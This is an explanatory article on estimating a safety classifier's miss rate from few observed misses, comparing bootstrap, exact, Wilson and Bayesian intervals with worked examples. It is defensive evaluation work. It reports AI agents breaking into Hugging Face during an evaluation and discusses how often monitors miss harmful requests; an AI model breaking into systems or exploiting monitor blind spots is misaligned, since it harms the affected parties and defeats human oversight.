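# How to report a safety classifier's miss rate when very few misses were observed

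## What a miss rate measures and what an error bar claims

A safety classifier is a program that flags harmful items in an AI model's traffic, such as a prompt that asks for help with a cyberattack or an answer that explains how to make a weapon. Depending on the system, a flag blocks the exchange, sends it to a more resource-intensive check or alerts a person. The most important error is a miss, which is a harmful item that the classifier does not flag. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier misses. Evaluators estimate it by running the classifier on items whose correct labels they know and counting the misses. With a good classifier the count is small, often zero, one or two, and a percentage computed from so few misses can be far from the miss rate in actual use.

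Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sorts most deployed classifiers into three types. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model given written instructions to label an item as harmful or harmless. An activation probe is a much smaller model that takes as input the internal states, or activations, of the model it protects. It needs very little compute to run because the protected model has already computed those states, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

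Developers often chain these types together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cyber requests and passes whatever it flags to a trained language-model classifier. The results from both stages determine whether the conversation is blocked. A harmful request that gets past the probe never reaches the classifier, so the miss rate that matters to the outside world is that of the whole chain.

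### Four outcomes and one denominator

Each test item is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or does not. The counts in this table come from an invented test of 100,000 prompts, 50 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful item | caught (true positive): 49 | miss (false negative): 1 |
| Harmless item | false alarm (false positive): 100 | correctly passed (true negative): 99,850 |

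The miss rate uses only the first row:

miss rate = misses / (misses + harmful items caught) = 1/50 = 2%

Many papers instead report recall, the share of harmful items the classifier caught, which here is 49/50, or 98%. The miss rate and recall always add up to 100%.

The calculation does not use the 99,950 harmless prompts. Only the 50 harmful prompts count as observations for the miss rate, so evaluators could add another million harmless prompts without learning anything more about it. One more miss would double the observed miss rate to 4%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a set of 2,000 texts with 300 positive cases, where the sample size for recall is 300.

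Overall accuracy, the share of all prompts that the classifier gets right, doesn't show how often it misses harmful ones. The classifier in the table is right on 99.9% of prompts. A program that never flagged anything would be right on 99.95% of them and would miss every harmful one.

A miss rate can also vary greatly with the population of harmful items, so a figure such as 3% is incomplete without a description of the items in the denominator. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study missed 3.0% of cyberattack requests placed inside very long prompts, 8.6% of short ones, 26% of those spread over several turns of conversation, and 42% of those rewritten as stories by another model. Karne grouped requests by whether the protected model would have answered them. Among indirectly worded requests, the classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those the model refused but only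 4% of those it answered, and misses in the second group are the ones that let harm through.

In Example A, a simpler case, evaluators collect 300 harmful prompts independently, so the outcome on one prompt doesn't help predict the outcome on the next. They run the classifier on all 300, and it misses 2. The observed miss rate is 2/300, or 0.67%.

### Decisions that depend on the figure

Choosing the threshold is the most routine of these decisions. Probes and many fine-tuned classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the score above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but raises more false alarms. Developers commonly fix the false alarm rate first and then measure the resulting miss rate. Karne set each classifier to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*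 (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic set the main classifier in one of their systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat traffic. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted mix of the two error rates. An early version of the mix led to extremely high miss rates, so they gave misses more weight.

Harmless prompts are more plentiful than harmful ones, so there is usually much more data for estimating the false alarm rate than the miss rate. Karne used 10,000 harmless prompts to estimate the false alarm rate and 647 harmful requests to estimate the miss rate.

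Decisions to release a model rely on classifiers too. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with protections that include real-time classifiers, and its judgement that these protections make the catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible" depends partly on how much the classifiers miss. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model at the Critical level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) likewise ties the model's release to stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

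After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI wrote that, based on retrospective testing, the safeguards it had in production at the time would have prevented the incident. That claim is about one known sequence of events. To say how often the same safeguards would fail against other attacks of this kind, we need a miss rate estimated over a population of them and some idea of how far off that estimate might be.

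### Confidence intervals, coverage and upper bounds

Rates computed from a few events can look far more settled than they are. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack their systems and counted the high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The testers found 2 in 226,000 queries against one system and 5 in 569,000 against another. Per thousand queries that comes to 0.00885 and 0.00878, which agree to within one per cent. One more discovery against the first system would have raised its rate by half. (These are not miss rates, since the denominator counts the attackers' queries, but the arithmetic of small counts is the same.)

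The true miss rate is the rate evaluators would find if they could run the classifier on every harmful item in the population. A test gives an estimate of that rate, and a different set of prompts could give a different estimate. Suppose the true rate in example A is 1%. Sets of 300 independent prompts would then contain three misses on average, but about 5% of the sets would contain none, 22% exactly two, and 8% six or more. About 42% of the sets would contain two misses or fewer. The observed rate of 0.67% (two misses) therefore does not prove that the classifier meets a requirement of, say, at most 1%, because a classifier with a true rate slightly above 1% would often do as well.

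A confidence interval puts a range around the estimate to allow for this variation. Evaluators compute it from the test data by a fixed procedure, and the percentage describes how often that procedure should produce a range containing the true miss rate. If a hundred teams each drew their own 300 prompts and computed a 95% confidence interval, about 95 of the intervals should contain the true miss rate. No team could tell from its own data whether its interval did.

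If evaluators repeated a test on many new samples and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true miss rate. People very often misread the 95% as the probability that the true rate lies within the one interval reported. The true rate is a fixed quantity, so any particular interval either contains it or does not. To attach a probability to the miss rate itself, evaluators need a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an assumption about how plausible each possible rate was before the test.

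Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true rate. It need not equal the interval's stated percentage, called the nominal level. A single test can't show coverage because the true rate is unknown, so statisticians estimate it by simulation. They pick a true rate, generate thousands of samples from it, compute an interval from each and count how many intervals contain the true rate. Anglin did this for seven kinds of interval, with samples of 10 to 250 and true success rates between 50% and 95%. A good 95% procedure has coverage of about 95% and intervals as narrow as that coverage allows. If the coverage is only 80%, the intervals are too narrow and fail to contain the true rate four times as often as the nominal level implies.

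For a safeguard, the top of the range usually matters more than the bottom, because few decisions depend on whether the classifier might be better than it looked. Evaluators can therefore report a one-sided interval, which runs from zero to an upper bound. This bound is the highest miss rate compatible with the data at the stated confidence. If it is 5% with 95% confidence, a true rate above 5% would have produced as few misses as were observed, or fewer, in less than one sample in twenty. Over repeated samples, the bound should be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

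A two-sided 95% interval normally puts a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while a one-sided 95% upper bound puts the full 5% at the top. On the same data, the one-sided bound is therefore lower than the top of the two-sided interval, so readers need to know which one is reported.

An error bar also covers only the variation that its procedure takes into account. For example, Kramár and colleagues show two kinds of 95% interval on the same chart. They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. The error bars for probes show how much the result would vary if they repeated this training and selection with the same test prompts. They ran the prompted language model only once, and its error bar shows how much the result would vary with different test prompts. A miss rate like the one in example A needs the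 second kind of interval, which accounts for chance in which prompts were sampled and assumes that the prompts represent the population and are labelled correctly.

### The percentile bootstrap

Evaluators of classifiers often get their intervals by resampling the test items. The usual version is the percentile bootstrap, and for example A it goes like this:

1. Draw 300 prompts at random from the 300 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some prompts will turn up two or three times in the new set and others not at all.
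2. Compute the miss rate in the new set.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, typically 1,000 to 10,000, and keep every result.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. With 1,000 repetitions, the 25th and the 975th values are the ends of the 95% interval.

Evaluators cannot collect a thousand fresh sets of harmful prompts, so they treat their sample as the population and redraw sets from it. They use the spread in miss rate among the redrawn sets to estimate the spread among fresh ones.

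If the test also contains harmless prompts, redrawing from all the prompts together changes the number of harmful ones from set to set. With the 100,000 prompts in the earlier table, one set might have 40 harmful prompts and another 60. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark of a security filter for language models, avoids this by redrawing harmful and harmless items separately, so that every set has the original number of each. It also notes that more repetitions (it uses 10,000) only make the ends of the interval more stable from one run to the next. The interval's width depends on the number of test items, so more repetitions don't narrow it.

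An advantage of the bootstrap is that the same procedure works for any metric. A plain proportion such as the miss rate has several textbook formulas for its interval, but many of the figures evaluators report are not plain proportions. Anglin gives the example of F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful), which has no readily available interval formula. To bootstrap it, one computes F1 in every redrawn set. *Gate AI* applies the same procedure to F1, precision, recall, the false alarm rate and the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. Karne uses it for a ratio of two recalls. On indirectly worded requests, Llama Guard 3's recall was 6.4 times as high for requests the model refused as for those it answered, with a 95% interval from 4.0 to 12.9. The bootstrap takes a few lines of code and avoids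 the effort of working out a formula for that ratio.

The percentile bootstrap is convenient, but when the true rate is close to zero, its intervals can contain that rate less often than they should. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a paper on the automated checking of code and data, found that in simulations with related test problems, a nominal 95% percentile bootstrap interval contained a true rate of 3% only about 80% of the time.

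## Why resampling the prompts understates the uncertainty

The simulations behind that 80% figure used related test problems, but the percentile bootstrap also falls short when every prompt is independent. The reason lies in how it builds the redrawn sets. In example A, with 2 misses among 300 harmful prompts, each of the 300 draws picks a miss with probability 2/300. The number of misses in a redrawn set therefore follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. For n harmful prompts with x observed misses, the chance that a redrawn set contains exactly k misses is

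P(k) = C(n, k) · (x/n)^k · (1 − x/n)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of n. In example A, 13.4% of redrawn sets contain no miss, 27.1% contain one, 27.2% two, 18.1% three, 9.0% four, 3.6% five and 1.6% more than five. Cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% leaves zero to five misses, or an interval from 0% to 1.67%.

These percentages show how the count would vary if the true miss rate were exactly the observed 0.67%. For an upper bound, evaluators need to know how high the true rate could be and still produce two or fewer misses reasonably often. If it were 1.67%, the top of the bootstrap interval, sets of 300 prompts would contain five misses on average, but 12% of them would contain two or fewer. A two-sided 95% interval should extend up to the rate at which only 2.5% of sets would contain two or fewer, which is 2.39% for example A. This is the upper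 end of the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval, which comes from solving the binomial formula for the true rate.

The two answers differ because miss counts vary more when the true miss rate is higher. Their standard deviation is 1.4 misses at a true rate of 0.67% and 2.6 misses at 2.39%. A true rate well above the observed one can therefore produce only two misses by chance. The bootstrap uses only the smaller standard deviation, so the upper end of its interval is too low.

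### The shortfall for each number of misses

The next table gives both 95% intervals as numbers of misses. Dividing them by the number of harmful prompts gives the rates. The figures use the Poisson distribution, which is very close to the binomial when the miss rate is low and the test has at least about a hundred harmful prompts.

| Misses observed | Percentile bootstrap | Exact interval | Chance of seeing so few misses if the bootstrap's upper end were the true average |
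|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 20% |
| 2 | 0 to 5 | 0.2 to 7.2 | 12% |
| 3 | 0 to 7 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 8% |
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 7% |
| 10 | 4 to 17 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 5% |

Every figure in the last column should be 2.5%. The bootstrap interval is also too low at both ends, so widening it slightly would not correct it. For five observed misses, the bootstrap gives a range of 1 to 10, but the exact range is 1.6 to 11.7.

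Resampling the prompts works worst when the classifier missed none of them, which is the result developers most like to report. No redrawn set can then contain a miss, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which is correct only if the true miss rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is 1% and each test has 100 harmful prompts. The chance that a test shows no misses is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. Every such test produces an interval that excludes the true rate, so the nominal 95% interval has a coverage of at most 63.4%. For a given number of prompts, the interval is least reliable for very good classifiers. If the true rate is 0.1%, for example, about 90% of 100-prompt tests show no misses, and coverage cannot exceed 10%.

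Samples with one or two misses also reduce coverage. At a true rate of 1.1%, about 16% of sets of 300 prompts contain one miss or none. The bootstrap interval for one miss in 300 ends at three misses, or 1%, so it also excludes the true rate. Coverage is therefore at most 84%, even though only 4% of the sets contain no misses.

### Tests with very few harmful prompts

Redrawing harmful and harmless prompts together can also produce sets with no harmful prompts, where the miss rate is zero divided by zero. If the test is large and only k of its prompts are harmful, the share of such sets is about e^−k, which is 0.7% for five harmful prompts, 5% for three and 37% for one. Depending on its code, the program may drop these sets, record a miss rate of zero or stop with an error.

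If the classifier caught all five harmful prompts, the first two choices both give an interval from 0% to 0%. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 45%, because a classifier that misses 45% of harmful prompts would still catch all five about 5% of the time. Redrawing harmful and harmless prompts separately, as *Gate AI* does, avoids the undefined sets but still gives a zero-width interval.

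Ratios have a similar problem when the count in the denominator is zero. Karne splits the comparison between refused and answered requests by type of harm. The protected model answered 21 of the 37 indirectly worded cyber requests, and Llama Guard 3 caught none of those 21. The ratio of its recall on refused requests to its recall on answered ones is therefore infinite. Every resample of the 21 answered requests will also contain no catches, so the bootstrap gives no information about how large the ratio really is.

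### What the theory of the bootstrap guarantees

In *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap*, Bickel and Freedman (1981) proved that the bootstrap, invented in 1979, works in large samples for many common statistics, and they also gave counterexamples. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Bootstrap asymptotics*, the standard references can still leave the impression that bootstrap methods often work whatever the true value is.

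The lecture notes *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap* and the review *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) both give a well-known counterexample, in which the goal is to estimate the highest value a quantity can take. The natural estimate is the largest value in the sample. About 63% of redrawn sets contain that value, and none contains a larger one, so the redraws show very little about how far the true maximum might lie above it. A test with no misses has the same problem in a more extreme form, because the redraws contain only outcomes the evaluators have already seen, so none contains a miss.

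The bootstrap can also fail when the true value is at or near a limit it cannot cross, as a miss rate near zero is. In the standard example, from Andrews (2000), the true average of some quantity cannot be negative, so the estimate is the sample average, or zero if the sample average is negative. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* shows that in large samples the bootstrap gets the distribution of the estimation error right if the true average is above zero, but not if it is exactly zero. Some samples will have a positive average by chance, and the bootstrap then treats that positive number as the truth. *Inference under random limit bootstrap measures* (2019) finds the same difficulty in models that predict financial returns. The bootstrap distribution can keep depending on chance variation in the sample, no matter how large the sample gets.

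Unlike in Andrews's example, the bootstrap becomes accurate for a miss rate as the test grows, if the true rate is above zero and stays fixed, because the test eventually contains many misses. But a test can have a huge number of prompts and still few misses. If many teams each test a classifier on enough prompts to expect one miss, about 37% of them will see none and report an interval of zero width. Another 37% will see one miss and report an upper end of three misses, and 18% will see two and report an upper end of five. These shares are practically the same for 1,000 prompts per team as for a million, as long as the expected number of misses stays at one. The guarantee for large samples therefore requires many misses, not just many prompts.

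Beran's *Diagnosing Bootstrap Success* suggests graphs for judging whether the bootstrap is trustworthy in a given analysis, and *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) measures how far the bootstrap distribution is from the normal curve it should resemble. A simpler check for a miss rate is the share of redrawn sets with no misses, which is roughly e^−x for x observed misses: 37% for one, 14% for two, 5% for three and under 1% for five. A tall bar at zero in the histogram of redrawn rates means that the percentile interval is unreliable.

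### More redraws and other kinds of bootstrap

More redraws would not widen the interval, because the binomial percentages above already describe infinitely many of them. In example A, the upper end is five misses with either 1,000 or a million redraws. When no misses were observed, the upper end is zero for any number of redraws.

More elaborate versions of the bootstrap can help when there are at least a few misses. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, uses the same redrawn sets but takes the ends of the interval from different percentiles. It corrects for any shift between the redrawn rates and the observed rate, and for the spread growing as the rate rises. In example A, it can move the upper cut from the 97.5th percentile to about the 99.8th, which gives seven misses, or 2.33%, close to the exact 2.39%. But the result depends on how the program handles ties. About 27%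 of the redrawn sets contain exactly two misses, the same as the original sample. The upper end is seven if the program counts half of these ties as below the observed rate. If it counts none of them, the bias correction works in the opposite direction and the upper end goes back to five.

A studentised bootstrap divides each redrawn set's deviation from the observed rate by that set's own standard error. This adjusts for the growing spread, but a set without misses has a standard error of zero. In example A, 13% of the redrawn sets have no misses, far more than the 2.5% cut-off, so the upper end is infinite, which for a miss rate means 100%. Dropping those sets is worse, because the upper end then falls to 1.14%, lower than the ordinary bootstrap's. The method starts to work at four misses, where its upper end is 10 misses, close to the exact interval's 10.2.

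The basic bootstrap reflects the percentile interval around the observed rate. For example A this gives a range from −0.33% to 1.33%, with an impossible lower end and an upper end that is too low. *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026) compared the basic and percentile methods in simulations of a different quantity that also has a limit. Well away from the limit, the basic interval had 94.2% coverage and the percentile interval 93.5%. Close to it, the basic interval's coverage was only 73.4%, while the percentile interval's was 94.8%. The percentile bootstrap can therefore perform well near a limit, although the paper cautions that its simulations do not prove the method valid there. The result also offers little reassurance about an observed miss rate of zero, because every redrawn set then has the same miss rate.

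Other repairs change how the sets are drawn. Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet describe drawing fewer items than the original set contains as working in all known realistic examples of bootstrap failure. *Inconsistency of bootstrap* (2010) shows that both this method and a smoothed version of the bootstrap fix a failure in estimating a probability curve that only slopes downwards. These results apply to large samples. If the original test has no misses, a smaller draw from it has none either.

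Smoothing means drawing from a slightly blurred copy of the data. A record of only caught and missed prompts can't be blurred, but evaluators could add random noise to the classifier's scores and count how many harmful prompts then fall below the threshold. The upper end of the interval would depend on how much noise they chose, which is an assumption about harmful prompts that score just below the threshold. They could also add a fraction of an imaginary miss. Redrawing 300 prompts at a rate of half a miss in 301 gives an upper end of two misses, or 0.67%, while the exact interval for no misses in 300 ends at 1.22%. The exact interval doesn't require choosing an amount of noise or a number of imaginary misses, and I know of no choice of either that is right for every test.

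### Two zero-width intervals from 2026

Li and Li (2026) ran into this problem in a test they designed for *When Does Correction Become Repair?*. They studied language models that must decide whether to call a software tool, ask for more information, answer directly or decline. When a detector flagged a decision as likely wrong, they altered the model's internal states to correct it. They also needed to know how often this broke decisions that had been right, and the statistics for these broken decisions are the same as for classifier misses. Before running the final tests, they set ten conditions that a correction had to meet, including that the bootstrap's 95% upper bound on the share of broken decisions be at most 5%.

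For the model Qwen3-8B, none of the 211 decisions that had been right became wrong. The bootstrap upper bound on the rate of broken decisions was 0%, while the exact one-sided bound was 1.41%. Li and Li point out that, with no broken decisions observed, the bootstrap bound would have been below their 5% limit however small the test. The exact bound is also below 5%, so using it would not have changed the verdict, but they recommend that anyone writing such a rule now specify a bound that remains informative for rare events.

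The denominator made a much larger difference. The detector had acted on only 6 of the 211 decisions, and the other 205 were never at risk. With none of the 6 broken, the exact bound is 39.3%. The table compares the two kinds of bound for this model and for the decisions at risk in two other models. Li and Li report the exact bounds, and the bootstrap figures in the last three rows follow from the binomial distribution.

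| Broken decisions | Bootstrap, one-sided 95% upper bound | Exact, one-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 211 (Qwen3-8B, all correct decisions) | 0% | 1.4% |
| 0 of 6 (Qwen3-8B, decisions at risk) | 0% | 39.3% |
| 1 of 50 (Qwen3-4B, decisions at risk) | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| 1 of 11 (Gemma-2-9B, decisions at risk) | 27.3% | 36.4% |

In the second case, Karne further trained the safety classifier Qwen3Guard on harmful requests, each worded indirectly, directly and bluntly. The test used held-out requests that the protected model had refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one. The trained classifier let none of them through, and the paper reports the result as .000, with a 95% bootstrap interval of [.000, .000].

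The denominator, 88 requests, appears in a different table from the interval. It gives an exact one-sided upper bound of 3.3%, and a two-sided 95% interval would end at 4.1%. The printed result is an average over three training runs, but these don't provide 264 independent observations, because all three versions were tested on the same 88 requests. Results on an overlapping group of requests also suggest that the trained classifier isn't perfect. It caught 97.8% of the 105 held-out requests that the model answered in their indirect wording, a miss rate of 2.2% with a bootstrap interval from 0% to 5.3%.

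The same table shows that tests of very different sizes can produce zero-width intervals. For another version of the classifier, it gives a false alarm rate of 0.0% [0.0, 0.0] on 2,000 harmless prompts in indirect wording. If there were no false alarms, the exact one-sided bound would be 0.15%. The bound for the 88 harmful requests is more than twenty times as high, although the two printed intervals look alike.

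### When the bootstrap is good enough

The bootstrap interval gets closer to the exact interval as misses accumulate. At 10 misses its upper end is about 8% too low (17 rather than 18.4), at 30 misses 4% too low (41 rather than 42.8), and at 100 misses 1% too low (120 rather than 121.6). There is no sharp cut-off, but below about ten misses the error is large enough to affect decisions. The same applies to catches when a classifier misses nearly everything. For a plain miss rate on independent prompts, evaluators don't need the bootstrap at any count, because standard statistical software computes the exact interval.

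The bootstrap is more useful for figures that have no simple formula, provided the counts behind them are all reasonably large. Li and Li report that 52 decisions on Qwen3-8B moved away from the original error, and that 38 of these reached the correct action. Their bootstrap interval for that share is 60% to 85%, close to the exact interval of about 59% to 85%. The precision of a ratio depends mostly on its smallest count. Karne's ratio of 6.4 for Llama Guard 3 depends on only 14 caught requests among the 340 that the model answered. A percentile bootstrap interval for that count runs from 7 to 22, and the exact interval runs from 7.7 to 23.5. The bootstrap is accurate enough here to support the claim that recall was several times as high on refused requests. If prompts are related or misses have unequal weights, the bootstrap needs more events than these figures suggest.

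A combined score can hide the problem, because its bootstrap interval may have a normal width even when the interval for one of its components has zero width. Suppose a classifier catches all 50 harmful prompts in a test and also flags 100 harmless ones. Its recall is 100% in every redrawn set that contains a harmful prompt. Its F1 score still varies, because the number of false alarms changes from set to set, as does the number of harmful prompts if the evaluators redraw all prompts together. The interval for F1 therefore looks normal, even though no redrawn set contains a miss. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate from that test is 5.8%.

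## Choosing an interval for a plain count of misses

With dozens of misses, the standard intervals for a miss rate nearly agree. In an example from Anglin, a classifier catches 264 of 300 positive items, and two common formulas give intervals of 8.3% to 15.7% and 8.8% to 16.2% for its miss rate. With no misses, the upper limit from one accepted method can be 50% higher than that from another, so evaluators should choose the method before they see the count.

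The methods below assume that the harmful prompts are independent and count equally. In the formulas, n is the number of harmful prompts, x is the number of misses, and p is a possible value of the true miss rate. The number z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

### The normal approximation

The textbook formula, called the Wald interval, takes the observed rate r = x/n and adds and subtracts a multiple of its standard error:

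r ± z · √(r(1 − r)/n)

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent outcomes is approximately normally distributed. In example A, with 2 misses in 300, the standard error is 0.47 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from −0.25% to 1.59%.

When a test of this size has one, two or three misses, the formula gives a negative lower end, which is impossible for a miss rate. With no misses, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The formula also gives an upper end that is too low because, like the bootstrap, it uses the spread at the observed rate.

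*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) describes the coverage of the Wald interval as erratic and warns that common textbook rules for when it is safe "cannot be trusted". *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) notes that the interval was nevertheless in near universal use. One popular textbook rule requires at least five events. Five misses in 300 prompts meet that rule, but the Wald interval's upper limit is 3.12%, compared with 3.85% for the exact interval.

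### The exact interval and the rule of three

The upper end of the exact interval is the rate p at which x or fewer misses would occur in only 2.5% of tests:

P(0) + P(1) + … + P(x) = 0.025, where P(k) is the earlier binomial formula with p in place of x/n

The lower end is the rate at which x or more misses would occur in only 2.5% of tests, or zero if x is zero. The interval in example A is 0.08% to 2.39%. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.975, x+1, n−x) returns the upper end. Replacing 0.975 with 0.95 gives the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is 2.08% in example A.

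When there are no misses, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)^n, and evaluators can find the one-sided 95% bound by hand:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 300 prompts without a miss, the rule gives 1%, and the exact bound is 0.99%. The rule is more conservative in small tests. For 20 prompts without a miss, it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

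When no misses are observed, the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Since ln 0.025 is −3.689, the limit is about 3.7/n. For 300 prompts, the exact solution is 1.22%.

Using 3/n as the top of the two-sided interval only when there are no misses lowers the whole procedure's coverage to about 94% when the true average is just above three misses per test. Some people argue for 3/n because an interval that starts at zero can't be too high and so doesn't need the 2.5% set aside for that error. But the team would have used the two-sided formula, which sets aside that 2.5%, if it had seen a few misses. The drop in coverage is small, and evaluators can avoid it by deciding in advance whether to report an interval or an upper bound.

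### Three approximate methods

The exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. Because misses come in whole numbers, the chance of error on each side cannot be exactly 2.5% at every true rate, so the method keeps it at or below that level everywhere. For example, when the true average is one miss per test, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate about 98% of the time.

The mid-P interval reduces this excess by counting only half the probability of the observed result. Its upper end solves

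P(0) + … + P(x − 1) + ½ · P(x) = 0.025

and its lower end uses the same idea from the other side. For example A it runs from 0.11% to 2.18%. With no misses the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the upper end of the two-sided mid-P interval is the familiar 3/n.

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but corrects the main fault of the Wald formula. It includes every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it computes the standard error at p. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

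(x + z²/2 ± z · √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

In example A, the numerator is 3.92 ± 3.36 and the denominator is 303.84, so the interval runs from 0.18% to 2.40%. With no misses, the upper end is z²/(n + z²), or about 3.8/n.

Agresti and Coull proposed a simpler version in 1998 that adds two imaginary misses and two imaginary catches to the data and then uses the Wald formula. Example A becomes 4 misses in 304, with an interval from 0.03% to 2.60%. The upper end is high for such small counts, and with no misses the lower end is still negative.

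### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian calculation starts with an assumption about the true miss rate, called the prior. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, and the middle 95% of that distribution is a 95% credible interval. Given the prior and the data, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval.

Beta distributions, which have two parameters, a and b, are convenient priors for a miss rate. After x misses in n prompts, the posterior is also a beta distribution, with parameters a + x and b + n − x. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) gives equal weight to every miss rate from 0% to 100%. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½) puts more weight near the two extremes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses the uniform prior so that the benchmark results, rather than prior beliefs, determine the interval.

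For Example A, the interval is 0.21% to 2.38% with the uniform prior and 0.14% to 2.12% with the Jeffreys prior. The uniform prior's upper end is so close to the exact one because it equals the exact upper end for the same number of misses in a test with one more prompt. With no misses, the middle 95% of either posterior starts slightly above zero and excludes a perfect classifier, so evaluators usually set the lower end to zero.

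The table gives the upper ends of the two-sided 95% intervals for 300 harmful prompts, with the whole interval for example A.

| Method | 0 misses | 1 miss | 2 misses (example A) | 3 misses | 4 misses | 5 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 0.99% | −0.25% to 1.59% | 2.13% | 2.63% | 3.12% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% | 1.00% | 0% to 1.67% | 2.33% | 2.67% | 3.33% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.83% | 1.55% | 0.14% to 2.12% | 2.64% | 3.14% | 3.61% |
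| Mid-P | 0.99% | 1.63% | 0.11% to 2.18% | 2.70% | 3.18% | 3.65% |
| Uniform prior | 1.22% | 1.84% | 0.21% to 2.38% | 2.88% | 3.37% | 3.83% |
| Exact | 1.22% | 1.84% | 0.08% to 2.39% | 2.89% | 3.38% | 3.85% |
| Wilson | 1.26% | 1.86% | 0.18% to 2.40% | 2.90% | 3.38% | 3.84% |
| Agresti-Coull | 1.57% | 2.10% | 0.03% to 2.60% | 3.07% | 3.54% | 3.99% |

### What the simulations found

In Anglin's simulations with a true success rate of 95%, the nominal 95% Wald and percentile bootstrap intervals each contained the true rate only 66% of the time with 20 items. With 10 items, coverage was 40% for Wald and 38% for the bootstrap. The main cause is that both methods give a zero-width interval when a sample contains no errors, which happens in 60% of 10-item samples at this success rate.

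The exact interval's coverage was at least 95% almost everywhere. Wilson's coverage fell as low as 89%, at 11 items and a success rate of 95%, while Agresti-Coull's never fell below 92.5%. The BCa bootstrap was unreliable with fewer than 75 items at a 95% success rate. Anglin recommends Agresti-Coull as the default for independent items because it is simple and has good coverage, and considers Wilson and the exact interval reasonable alternatives.

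The simulated success rates stop at 95%, so the lowest miss rate tested is 5%, well above what developers of good safety classifiers hope to show. The results still partly apply to lower miss rates, because coverage at low rates depends mainly on the expected number of misses. Ten items at a 5% miss rate give an average of half a miss, as do 1,000 items at 0.05%. But the simulations don't cover averages below half a miss.

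The Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial at low rates, can fill this gap. Wilson's coverage falls to about 84% when the true average is just under 0.18 misses per test, or a rate of about 0.06% in a 300-prompt test. About 16% of such tests contain at least one miss, and their intervals all start above the true rate, which makes the classifier look worse than it is. This matters less for a safety decision than an error in the other direction, but it means the lower end of a Wilson interval is not very reliable when there is only one miss.

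Bowyer and colleagues averaged their results over many possible models by drawing 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Wald and bootstrap intervals did worse with fewer questions. Wilson and uniform-prior intervals came close to the stated level at every size, and the exact interval was wider than necessary.

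The 92.5% coverage is an average over success rates, and only about one simulated model in twenty had an error rate below 5%. For a classifier with a true miss rate of 1%, the Wald interval's coverage on 100 harmful prompts is only 63%. The design also favours the uniform prior, because the true rates were drawn from that same distribution, which guarantees that a credible interval has the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with true rates that the uniform prior describes badly, including some clustered around 83% or 17%. Their Bayesian intervals became too wide in small samples and improved as the data grew. They tried no fixed rate above 95%, so these experiments didn't test very low miss rates either.

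### Bootstraps with imaginary observations

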